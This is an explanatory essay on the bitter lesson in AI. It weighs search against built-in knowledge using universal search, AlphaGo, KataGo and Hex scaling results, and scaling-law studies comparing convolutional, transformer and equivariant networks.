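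The right measure of search effort is the length of a run divided by its probability. For example, a program looking for a 60-bit answer could guess the first 20 bits and search through the other 40. Each run would be about a million times shorter, but only about one run in a million would succeed. The measure stays the same, as it should, because guessing saves no effort overall.

A similar calculation shows when to abandon an attempt. If half of an agent's attempts succeed within 1,000 steps and the other half never end, stopping each one at 1,000 steps and starting again gives an answer within 2,000 steps on average. An agent that never restarts has a 50% chance of never getting an answer.

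The same formula applies to prompts. A prompt with ten bits of relevant information makes the search about 1,000 times faster, and one with a complete plan leaves only the time needed to carry it out.

Achille and Soatto also prove a limit on how much a learner can gain from past tasks. If a process generates independent tasks, past tasks help with a new one only by providing information about the process. The logarithm of the speed-up therefore can't exceed the Kolmogorov complexity of the process. (The paper states one version of the theorem as an equality, but the derivation supports only an upper limit.) Suppose our 60-bit answers come from a partly random process that takes 40 bits to describe. Then no number of past answers can make the search more than about 2^40 times faster.

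A simple world offers a solver little to learn. This seems to contradict the earlier case for simplicity, but a solver can quickly discover a simple rule from scratch, so knowing it in advance saves little. Past data save the most time when they contain many facts that a solver would be slow to work out.

Achille and Soatto assume that the ceiling for human text isn't low, since more training data would soon stop helping if it were. They rely on Hilberg's law, an empirical claim that the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of text, each n tokens (words or parts of words) long, grows as n^β. For natural language they take β to be about 0.8, so doubling the length of both stretches multiplies the shared information by about 1.7. Under this assumption, the possible speed-up has no fixed ceiling and is greater for longer solutions.

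The theory is much less reliable for calculating how much data a real model needs. It implies that solutions of 10,000 tokens require only about 100,000 tokens of training data. Achille and Soatto concede that this is far too low for a model trained from scratch. Real models have to see a fact several times before they identify it as useful, and the problems people give them often differ from their training data. The speed-up also leaves out the compute spent on training, so it doesn't show whether learning was worth that compute.

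They also warn that a system with more compute can get away with learning less. A system that gets 2^20 tries at a 60-bit answer must learn 40 bits from past data to succeed reliably. With 2^50 tries it needs only ten bits, and with 2^60 it needs none. It could then answer every question by brute force and learn nothing that transfers to harder problems. Achille and Soatto call such a system a savant and suggest penalising systems for the time they take during training.

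The support for this claim is a theoretical curve, not an experiment. Brute force also works only on small problems. The 100-step task with even odds at each step needs about 10^30 full attempts, so a system has to learn something about the task however much compute it has. The warning matters more when a developer trains a system on easy problems with a generous time limit and then takes a rising score as a sign of better reasoning.

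### When a better algorithm replaces the search

In all these calculations, a failed try reveals only that one candidate is wrong. Many problems have more structure than that. Suppose x, y and z are each 0 or 1, and we count 1 + 1 as 0:

- x + y = 1
- y + z = 1
- x + y + z = 0

Brute force tries up to eight combinations. But subtracting the first equation from the third gives z = 1. The second then gives y = 0, and the first gives x = 1. This method, Gaussian elimination, uses each equation in turn to remove an unknown from the rest.

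With n unknowns, brute force takes up to 2^n tries, while elimination takes roughly n³ steps. For 60 unknowns, that means about 10^18 tries against 216,000 steps, and for 1,000 unknowns, about 10^301 against a billion. With five times as much compute, brute force can handle two or three more unknowns, and elimination about 70% more. No likely growth in compute would let brute force catch up.

This example also shows that knowledge and search don't always trade off bit for bit. A program for Gaussian elimination takes a few hundred characters, or a few thousand bits, however many unknowns there are. It saves nearly 10,000 bits of search with 10,000 unknowns and nearly a million bits with a million unknowns, without favouring any particular answer before it receives the equations.

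Universal search would eventually find the method, but 2^L is far too large to be practical when L is a few thousand. Mathematicians found it by reasoning about the equations, which is in effect a search with a very good prior and many useful checks along the way. Once somebody has found such an algorithm, everyone else can use it without repeating the search. The case for compute alone therefore depends largely on whether compute can help systems discover algorithms as well as run existing ones.

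Nobody knows how many hard problems have a shortcut like this. There may be none for colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Researchers have found no method that is fast in every case, but they haven't proved that none exists. Intuitions about such limits have been wrong before. Levin recalls that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov challenged his seminar over the common belief that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, as the school method does. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method, and later ones brought the number of steps close to n. For million-digit numbers, n² is a million times n. An estimate of how much search a problem needs may only reflect the best method found so far.

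### Priors that mislead

A prior can also make a search slower than blind guessing, which gives each 60-bit string a probability of 2^−60. If a prior gives the correct string a probability of only 2^−70, a program that samples from it needs about 1,000 times as many tries as blind guessing. If the prior gives that string zero probability, the program will never find it.

Over a long task, a prior's confident mistakes greatly multiply the number of attempts needed, but the prior can still be much better than none. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each a choice between two options. A system is 99% sure of the right option at 90 steps and 99% sure of the wrong one at the other ten. Those ten steps multiply the number of full attempts it needs by 10^20, whereas tossing a coin for them would multiply it by only 1,024. Even so, the system needs about five billion times fewer attempts than one that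 tosses a coin at every step.

Learning can introduce errors of this kind. In Achille and Soatto's formula, the speed-up is less than one whenever the data make the right solution look less likely than before. Schmidhuber notes that a system that adjusts its prior after solving one problem may take longer to solve the next, and that working through a badly chosen series of practice tasks can take longer than solving the final task directly.

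A searcher can protect itself against a bad prior by dividing its time equally between the prior's suggestions and blind search. It will then take at most about twice as long as the better of the two would have taken alone, which is equivalent to adding one bit to the search. Schmidhuber describes the same trick for choosing between two planning methods. But if the prior is bad, the search can still take up to twice as long as blind search alone, or about 2 × 10^18 tries for a 60-bit answer.

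## What do chess, Go and Hex show about trading knowledge against search?

Two of Sutton's four cases are board games. The winning programs searched on an enormous scale, as he says, but each also had a strong prior. The biggest change between Deep Blue in 1997 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017 was that the prior no longer came from people.

### What the winning programs contained

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, had 480 custom chess chips. It used alpha-beta search, which looks ahead through moves and replies but skips lines that can't affect the decision. For example, if the program knows that one move keeps the game level and finds that the opponent has a winning reply to another, it can skip the remaining replies to that second move.

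No program can look ahead to the end of most chess games, so Deep Blue also needed a formula for scoring unfinished positions, called an evaluation function. Its designers wrote this by hand. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that the team had initially emphasised speed. One of his original goals for an earlier machine was to see what would happen if a chess computer ran a thousand times faster. But *Deep Blue* (2001), by Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, lists a complex evaluation function among the reasons for the victory, along with the hardware and the search. Deep Blue is good evidence for the power of search, but it also relied on human knowledge.

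Go was much less suited to this approach. A 19×19 board offers up to 361 moves at each turn, and a game can last 300 turns. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the roboticist Eric Jang, who had rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, estimated that there are around 361^300 possible sequences, or about 10^767. Programmers also struggled to write a formula to score a Go position, so their programs played fast random games from the position to the end and counted the wins. The programs reached amateur level this way, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that progress then stalled below professional strength.

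DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, got past this by learning its prior. One network learned to predict human players' moves from 30 million positions. Its accuracy was 57.0% with hand-made board features as extra input and 55.7% without them, according to lecture slides from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago. The best earlier system had reached 44.4%, so most of the improvement came from learning, although the network still learned from human games. A second network learned to estimate who would win, using games that AlphaGo played against itself.

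The gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of games, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts AlphaGo at nearly 3,000 Elo, but only about 2,200 with the value network alone and 2,400 with just the quick move-picker that it used for playing out games. The full system's lead of nearly 600 points over the stronger of these two versions means odds of roughly 30 to 1, so combining the parts made AlphaGo much stronger.

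AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It began with random play, learned only by playing against itself, and took just the black and white stones as input. After three days of training, as Silver and Hassabis reported in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind published these ratings:

| Program | Human games in training | Chips used in play | Elo |
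|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

GPUs and TPUs are chips that do many calculations at once. Ratings rose while the number of chips used in play fell, partly because the chips improved and partly because the networks did. The table leaves out training, and the total can't be worked out. DeepMind did not publish how many machines had played AlphaGo Zero's practice games, as Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) note in *ELF OpenGo*, a paper on Facebook's open-source version of the method.

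Researchers still built a lot into AlphaGo Zero, including the exact rules, a tree search they had designed, a convolutional network, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes DeepMind's successor, AlphaZero, which didn't use this symmetry and played chess, shogi and Go with the same search settings. By then, researchers were supplying only facts about how two-player games work and almost nothing about how to play any of them well.

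### How AlphaGo Zero searches

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move (the learned prior) and an estimate of the chance of winning. Jang explains that the move probabilities reduce the breadth of the search, because the program can mostly ignore bad moves, and the win estimates reduce its depth, because the program needn't play every line to the end.

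The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one. Each simulation adds a position to the tree:

1. The program moves down the tree, choosing the move with the highest score at each position, until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. It runs the network on this new position to get move probabilities and an estimate of the chance of winning.
3. It goes back up the path, adding one to the visit count of each move and including the new estimate in that move's average. The estimate switches sides at every turn, since a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

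The score for a move a is:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here, Q(a) is the average estimate from the simulations that went through move a, P(a) is the move's prior probability, and N(a) is how often the search has tried it. N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for exploring that is proportional to the prior and shrinks as the search keeps trying the same move.

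Suppose the search has made 100 visits from a position and c is 1.5, the value that Tian and colleagues used. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 70 visits and an average of 0.50, so its score is 0.50 + 9/71, or about 0.63. Move B has a prior of 0.05, four visits and an average of 0.55, so its score is 0.55 + 0.75/5, or 0.70. The search therefore tries B next. If B's average stays this high, B will get a growing share of the visits. When the simulations end, the program plays the move with the most visits.

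A very low prior can keep a search from trying a good move. If the best move so far averages 0.50 and the program counts an untried move as a loss, the untried move needs a bonus of at least 0.5 to be chosen. With a prior of p, that takes about 1/(9p²) visits, which is about 1,100 for a prior of 0.01 and 110,000 for a prior of 0.001. A search of 1,600 simulations would therefore never try the move with the lower prior. Making the prior ten times smaller requires a hundred times as much search, compared with ten times as much under the 1/p rule for random guessing.

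The program then uses the search to train the network. It adjusts the network's move probabilities towards each move's share of the visits, and its estimate of winning towards the actual result of the game. The search looks ahead, so its choice is usually better than the network's first guess. The network gradually learns to make that choice straight away, so the next search starts from a better guess.

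This lets the network learn from every move. Go's rules only score the finished game, and one win or loss is very weak evidence of which of 300 moves were good. The network's estimate is a learned, fallible check on each step, so the search avoids most of the exponential computation needed when checking only at the end.

### How much the search adds

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, by always playing the move it gave the highest probability. It scored 3,055 Elo, just below AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the professional Fan Hui. Search added 2,130 points. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program.

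KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020, also gets much stronger with more search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that its network plays like a weak professional without search, at about 2,738 on a scale of human ratings. Eight simulations a move put it among the world's top 500 players, and more than 128 make it superhuman. With 512 simulations it reaches about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human, an average gain of about 196 points for each of nine doublings. Tian and colleagues independently found that each doubling of search added about 200 points to their final model.

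They took this as a sign that their network was too small, since a better one would leave less for the search to correct. But some knowledge may be easier to calculate than to learn. In Go, a "ladder" is a long chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it. Whether the group escapes can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. A beginner can work this out by following the moves one at a time, but Tian and colleagues found that their network learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them, even after about 20 million practice games.

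### Hex

Hex gives a cleaner measure of the trade, because a researcher can make the game harder by enlarging the board, without changing the rules. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied the networks' width, depth and training length, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played about 700 million games against each other. Jones also played the best ones against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to locate perfect play on his scale of playing strength.

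On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute followed the same shape. It stayed flat at the level of random play, climbed steadily with the logarithm of compute, then flattened again at perfect play. Jones found that:

- ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo during the climb;
- a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games;
- each extra row (with its extra column) multiplies the compute needed to improve on random play by four, and the compute needed for perfect play by seven;
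- ten times as much training can replace about 15 times as much search during play.

The sevenfold increase is small compared with the growth in the number of ways to fill the board. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty, black or white, so that number grows by a factor of 3^17, or about 129 million. The networks must be learning patterns that apply to a huge number of positions they have never seen.

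But sevenfold increases compound quickly. Going from 9×9 to 19×19, the size of a full Go board, would multiply the compute for perfect play by 7^10, or about 280 million. This figure extrapolates the trend over ten board sizes that Jones didn't test. Perfect play on the 9×9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card, so the larger board would take nearly 100,000 years on the same card. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would increase 280-million-fold in about 12 years.

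The estimate is also very sensitive to the slope. When Jones rated his models only by their games against a single top player, the fitted curve implied a factor of about 9.6 per row instead of seven. Over ten rows, that compounds to a factor of nearly 7 billion instead of 280 million. A program also doesn't need to play anywhere near perfectly to beat people, and other programs had already surpassed human players on large Hex boards by 2020.

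The trade between training and search surprised Jones, who had expected compute to improve play much more when used for search than for training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. Because training helps in every position, it is worthwhile when a program will play a lot. If a program trained for a day needs 15 seconds a move, one trained for ten days would need only one second. On the same hardware, the time saved would make up for the extra nine days of training after about 56,000 moves. The trade stops once the program no longer searches.

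Jones also noticed that the two-thirds figure matches a simple model of competition. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, a player with twice the compute wins two-thirds of the time. He wondered whether playing Hex might amount to drawing from a pool of strategies, but treated the match as a coincidence until someone tested other games.

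The agreement between Jones's data and the simple model hasn't held up well. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game with a board whose quarters rotate. In both games, the odds of winning grew as compute to the power 0.55. A player with twice the compute therefore wins only about 59% of games, and one with ten times the compute is 220 Elo stronger. The simple model requires an exponent of 1, while Neumann and Gros put Jones's data at about 1.3, where doubling the compute gives a 71% win rate. They don't know whether the difference comes from the games or from the networks.

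A larger network can even play worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that ratings in checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Many different games of checkers or Oware lead to the same few endings, so these late positions appear unusually often in training. The largest networks got better at them but worse at the early positions that matter more. Oware models with other training settings reached higher ratings, so the drop wasn't just a result of the largest networks reaching perfect play.

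### Chess with and without search

AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program that used alpha-beta search, by 64 points to 36 in a 100-game match. *Truth From Zero* (2017) puts that margin at about 100 Elo and discusses criticism of how Stockfish was set up. The criticism matters because 100 Elo is a small lead, about half of what doubling the search adds in Go.

Alpha-beta search stayed competitive after AlphaZero's victory. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) names Stockfish 17 as the strongest chess engine, in a version from May 2025. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, but a small neural network now helps to judge positions. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that volunteers train, follows AlphaZero instead, and its *Alphazero Primer* gives the same selection rule as AlphaGo Zero's. Both programs combine a prior with search,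 but Stockfish pairs a prior that takes little compute with a very deep search, while Leela relies more on its network.

Other researchers have removed search from play altogether. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a DeepMind team had Stockfish 16 score positions from 10 million human games, then trained transformers to predict the scores. Their largest models played at grandmaster level against humans by choosing the move with the best predicted result. The models also did well on positions they hadn't seen, which the team says rules out memorisation.

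However, the models got their prior from an enormous amount of search that Stockfish had done in advance. The 2025 paper used the same method with Stockfish 17 and reports evidence that the resulting network can combine what it has learned when it faces positions unlike its training data.

A good network can also recognise things that are hard to find by search. The largest model in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) correctly judged a position to be drawn because of a "fortress", a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break through. Looking further ahead helps little in a fortress, since the stronger side can keep making harmless moves for a very long time. Ladders in Go are the opposite case, easier to work out by search than to recognise, so the strongest programs will probably keep combining networks with search.

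### Why games are a favourable case

Games support a strong version of Sutton's claim. Compute produced a better prior for Go than people could write down or supply through their own games, and the method carried over to chess and shogi with little change. Jang says that KataGo cut the compute needed to train a strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40, and that with AI models helping to write the code, a few thousand dollars of rented compute can now do what once cost DeepMind millions. The fortyfold saving came from better methods, so compute wasn't the only thing that changed.

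Most problems lack the features of Go that made this possible. A Go program knows exactly what position each move will lead to, so its search never relies on a wrong model of the world. It can also determine automatically who won at the end of the game. Human players settle the score by agreeing which stones are dead, so computer Go uses a stricter scoring rule that a program can apply without judgement.

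The third advantage is unlimited practice. Tian and colleagues' system generated its 20 million games in about 16 days on 2,000 GPUs, without human opponents or data. Because the system played itself, its opponent improved at the same rate as it did, which kept the practice at a useful level of difficulty. With more machines, they could have generated more games. A system that learns to run a company or treat patients can't do this, because each trial takes real time and a bad one does harm.

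A prior learned from self-play is limited by the range of positions that self-play reaches, so it can still have gaps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how researchers trained opponents to exploit KataGo, and these opponents beat it even when it ran at superhuman settings.

The free checker is probably the hardest of the three to replace. AlphaGo Zero's visit counts depend on the network's estimates of who is winning, and only the results of finished games correct those estimates. Without reliable results, each round of training could reinforce the network's mistakes, and more compute would only speed up that process.

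## Does built-in structure stop helping as training compute grows?

In Go, compute produced a better prior than people could supply, but the networks that learned it still had convolution built in. Sutton expects structure like this to lose its value as compute grows. Researchers can test this by training networks of many sizes, with and without the structure, and comparing how fast their errors fall as size increases.

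### How error falls with compute

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The standard one is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of the network's error on examples it hasn't seen. N is the number of adjustable weights in the network, and D is the amount of training data. The second term is the error from having too small a network, and the third is the error from having too little data. E is the irreducible error, which would remain even with a network of unlimited size and unlimited data, because in language, for example, nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to their results.

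*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, explains how to turn this into a law for compute. Training a transformer takes about six operations per weight for each piece of data, so C ≈ 6ND, and on a fixed budget a larger network gets less data. Suppose its builders let N grow as C^a, which leaves D to grow as C^(1−a). The two error terms then shrink as C^(−aα) and C^(−(1−a)β). The slower one eventually dominates, so the best choice of a makes them shrink at the same rate. This gives:

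L(C) = E + F/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

The exponent, γ, sets how fast the reducible error (the part above E) falls as compute grows. F sets the offset, which is how much compute it takes to reach a given error. A plot of reducible error against compute on logarithmic axes is a straight line. The exponent is the line's steepness, and a better offset shifts the whole line towards less compute.

Reducible error falls slowly with compute when the exponent γ is small. Halving it takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute. With an exponent of 0.05, that is 2^20, or about a million times, and even a 10% cut takes about eight times the compute. Small cuts can still matter a lot, as in Branwen's example of "he" and "she".

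### A testable version of the bitter lesson

In these terms, one version of the bitter lesson is that built-in structure improves the offset but not the exponent. A stronger version is that built-in structure makes the exponent worse, so a more general method eventually overtakes the structured one.

Take an invented example. Today, a structured method does as well as a general method that uses ten times the compute. The structured method has an exponent of 0.05 and the general one 0.06. If compute then grows by a factor of x, the structured method's error falls by x^0.05 and the general method's by x^0.06. The general method starts with an error 10^0.06 times as large, or about 15% larger, so it catches up when:

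x^0.01 = 10^0.06, which gives x = 10^6

The general method therefore overtakes after a further millionfold increase. The result depends heavily on the gap between the exponents:

| Exponent of the general method | Growth in compute before it overtakes | Time, if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | never overtakes | – |
| 0.055 | 100 billion times | 16 years |
| 0.06 | 1 million times | 9 years |
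| 0.07 | about 3,000 times | 5 years |

With equal exponents, the general method always needs ten times as much compute to match the method with built-in structure. But if compute grows fivefold a year, the general method stays only about 17 months behind.

The example also shows why this is hard to test. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the ratio between the two errors changes by only 7% over a thousandfold range of compute. Most experiments cover about that range, and differences in tuning can easily have a larger effect.

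*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) describes a common view that the choice among good architectures changes the loss only by a constant factor, and says the bitter lesson reinforces this view. The two don't fit together very well. If every architecture had the same scaling exponent, a structured method that started ahead would stay ahead at equal compute, and a general method could win only for some other reason, such as being easier to run on large clusters. The constant-factor view also doesn't always hold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the transformer's advantage over older recurrent networks grows with scale.

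Structure can also raise the floor, E. Convolution assumes that nearby pixels are related, but *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* points out that neighbouring pixels in a QR code don't help to predict each other. A network that can't represent the right answer levels off however much compute it gets, which is the plateau that Sutton describes. Hand-made summaries of the data can also raise E. Particle physicists usually give their networks tracks and other quantities they compute from the raw detector readout, and the network can't use any information these leave out. In *How to scale your HEP ML models*, moving to less processed inputs lowered the loss at every budget but hardly changed the exponent.

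### Convolution against attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, the best-known case of researchers removing built-in structure. The network cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. At the start of training, it has no information about which patches are next to each other, so it must learn this from the images.

The team trained vision transformers and ResNets, an established type of convolutional network, on random subsets of a collection of 303 million labelled images. With 9 million images, a vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute, but with 90 million or more it did better. On the full collection, vision transformers needed two to four times less compute than ResNets to reach the same scores. They also learned much of the structure that is built into convolutional networks.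 Patches in the same row or column ended up with similar position codes, and some parts of the network used information only from nearby patches.

This looks like the crossover in the example, but the comparison used an old convolutional network. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) complained that many papers compared vision transformers with weak convolutional networks, typically the original ResNet. They took a purely convolutional design from about the same time as the first vision transformers and trained it on 4 billion images, using 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. Its loss followed a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. The largest model scored 90.3% on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, or 90.4% with a small change to the final training stage. Three vision transformers had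 scored between 90.2% and 90.45%, and Smith and colleagues estimated that training these would take 120,000 to 280,000 core-hours on the same chips.

The comparison is inexact because the transformers had trained on a slightly smaller collection of images and the convolutional design was optimised for those particular chips. Scores this close are also not enough to tell whether the exponents differ. The result still undermines the claim that convolution had already reached its limit. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had earlier described another redesigned convolutional network that matched or beat transformers of similar size after training on a large dataset.

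Smith and colleagues think their result reinforces the bitter lesson, since compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. That is a weaker lesson than Sutton's, because if the choice hardly matters, building in convolution does little harm.

Results on medical scans give some support to the stronger lesson. In *nnFoundation* (2026), a project to train general models for 3D radiology, larger transformers did substantially better than small ones, while larger convolutional networks showed no consistent benefit. Every model trained for the same number of steps, though, so this compares model sizes and doesn't measure the compute exponent.

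Networks can also learn symmetries that nobody built in. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) introduced a measure of how closely a network respects a symmetry, and found that model size, the amount of data and the training recipe can matter more than the architecture. Even networks designed to respect a symmetry broke it in places because of how they sample an image. Networks of every kind respected the symmetries less closely on new images than on their training images.

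### Symmetry in three dimensions

Built-in structure is most likely to help when it is certain to be correct, as with the exact symmetries of physics. If you rotate a molecule, for example, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network with this property built in is called equivariant. Photographs have only rough symmetries, since upside-down faces are rare.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested it on simulations of three to ten solid objects falling and colliding. A network saw the objects at two moments and had to predict where they would be at the next. The researchers compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one that they had chosen for its close resemblance to it, at budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP. With the irreducible error set to zero, the fitted laws were:

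- ordinary: L = 1.03/C^0.268
- equivariant: L = 0.14/C^0.236

The equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary transformer's at every budget. To match it, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times the compute, given its scaling exponent. The two networks' exponents are statistically compatible, with 95% intervals of 0.213–0.284 for the ordinary transformer and 0.212–0.267 for the equivariant network. If the central values were exact, the ordinary transformer would overtake at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment. The data are equally consistent with the equivariant network keeping its advantage permanently.

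There are two reasons to treat the factor of 13 with caution. First, Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and found that two networks with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten. Their equivariant code used the chips less efficiently, so much of the equivariant network's advantage could disappear in practice until the code improves. Second, the "ordinary" transformer also had plenty of built-in structure. For example, both networks had to move each object as a rigid body, which substantially improved results in early tests.

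Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found something much more favourable to structure. They trained networks on 34 million molecules to predict each molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which normally takes slow quantum-mechanical calculations. All four of their designs pass messages between nearby atoms, but they build in different amounts of geometry:

| Network | Built-in geometry | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
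|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | no rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | more detailed shapes that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 6 times |

So their paper claims that symmetry improves the exponent, and the numbers support a steeper slope. The advantage of such a network grows with scale. Zhao and Ren (2026) explain in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that the ratio between two networks' reducible errors is proportional to compute raised to the difference between their exponents. The exponents in the top and bottom rows differ by 0.261, so each tenfold increase in compute widens the ratio by a factor of 1.8. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time in hours on identical hardware, and the slopes had the same order.

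It is less clear that symmetry is the cause. Zhao and Ren give a theoretical reason to expect symmetry to have some effect. Describing the positions of n atoms takes 3n numbers, but six of them give only the molecule's location and orientation. An equivariant network can ignore those six, and a space with fewer dimensions takes fewer weights to cover at a given level of detail. They calculate that this raises the exponent for model size by a fraction 6/(3n − 6), or 8% for the molecules in the experiment, which have about 27 atoms on average. But the measured exponent rose by nearly 200%, from 0.28 to 0.82.

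Ngo and Ravanbakhsh notice the mismatch and suggest that symmetry does more than remove dimensions. But the four networks also differ in how many atoms each message describes and in how much geometric detail they carry. The simpler version of eSEN was already equivariant, and giving it more geometric detail improved the exponent again, so that gain came from the added detail rather than from adding symmetry.

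Tuning is another possible explanation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh chose batch sizes (how many examples the network sees between adjustments) on networks with about a million weights and kept them for larger ones. The best batch size changes with the length of training, and *How to scale your HEP ML models* warns that fixing such settings at one level of compute can distort the slope. Uneven tuning has contributed to such errors before. The first major study of language models concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while a later one got C^0.5. Researchers have traced the difference partly to tuning and to how each study counted weights.

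A cleaner experiment would compare a network that has the right symmetry built in with one that has a wrong symmetry. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) describes such a control, a network with an equally large built-in symmetry that the task doesn't have. The comparison separates the benefit of a true assumption from the benefit of having fewer functions to choose from.

In both experiments, building in an exact symmetry helped even at the largest budgets tried, and there was no clear evidence that it worsens the exponent. Brehmer and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of symmetry, so I would give their result, a better offset with a similar exponent, more weight than the dramatic slopes for molecules. But their largest budget was a millionth of the roughly 10^25 FLOP they cite for the largest language models of the time.

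*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that equivariant networks can have steeper curves without being more accurate on small datasets. This reverses the usual expectation that structure helps at first and general methods do better later. The tutorial also cites complaints that these networks are hard to train and need careful tuning.

Protein structure prediction, by contrast, has moved away from built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2021 program for predicting the shapes of proteins, built rotational symmetry into the part of the network that places the atoms. AlphaFold 3 dropped it in 2024. Brehmer and colleagues report that its developers, like those of a recent model for the shapes of small molecules, found no benefit in building in the symmetry (equivariance) and instead trained on randomly rotated copies of each example, a method called data augmentation.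 These were practical decisions about particular systems rather than measurements of a scaling law, but they show that leading developers can give up a symmetry that is certainly true and still get excellent results.

### Why scarce data makes structure worth more

In the main runs of both symmetry experiments, the network saw a fresh example every time. Often that isn't possible, because each example needs an expensive simulation or an expert's label. The standard formula can't describe this case, since it doesn't distinguish between a new example and a repeat. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a version that does:

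L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^p/D^q

Here L₀ is the loss of a network that has learned nothing, T is the total number of examples the network sees, and D is how many of those are distinct. (I have renamed two of the exponents.) When h is small, the loss above E is roughly proportional to h. The first term in h falls as the network grows, and the second falls with more training, even on repeated examples. The third measures overfitting, in which a network learns the quirks of its particular examples. It rises with the size of the network, and only new examples reduce it.

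If D is fixed, more compute can remove the second term but not the other two. The first term raises the loss of small networks and the third raises the loss of large ones, so there is a best size and a limit to how low the loss can go. In a test with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was about 250,000 weights, and larger networks did worse. Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others at predicting the results of runs that used more compute or larger datasets, and theirs had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 cases.

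Suppose, for illustration, that α, p and q are all 0.5. At the best size, the first and third terms are equal, and their sum is proportional to D^−0.25. Ten times as many different examples would therefore cut the lowest reachable excess loss by about 44%. A built-in symmetry that made each example as useful as ten would have the same effect. Ten times the compute could match this tenfold advantage when data were plentiful, but no amount of compute can match it when data are limited.

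But a model can also get this knowledge from its training data instead of its architecture. Brehmer and colleagues also trained their networks with a fixed amount of compute on 2 million to 200 billion different tokens. The equivariant transformer's lead over the ordinary one grew substantially as the amount of data shrank. When they added randomly rotated copies of the data, the ordinary transformer became just as data-efficient, provided it went through the data thousands of times.

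Ngo and Ravanbakhsh got a less encouraging result when they trained on 1% of their molecules for 100 passes. Without rotated copies, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted and its scaling law broke down. Adding rotated copies made up for the missing data and restored the network's old exponent of about 0.14, but it didn't make the network any better at using compute, and eSEN's lead kept growing.

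Language models may run into the same limit. Bryant and Liu note that developers are starting to reuse text as the supply runs out. It is harder to see what built-in structure would help these models, because nobody knows of an exact symmetry of language comparable to rotation.

### Where the human knowledge went

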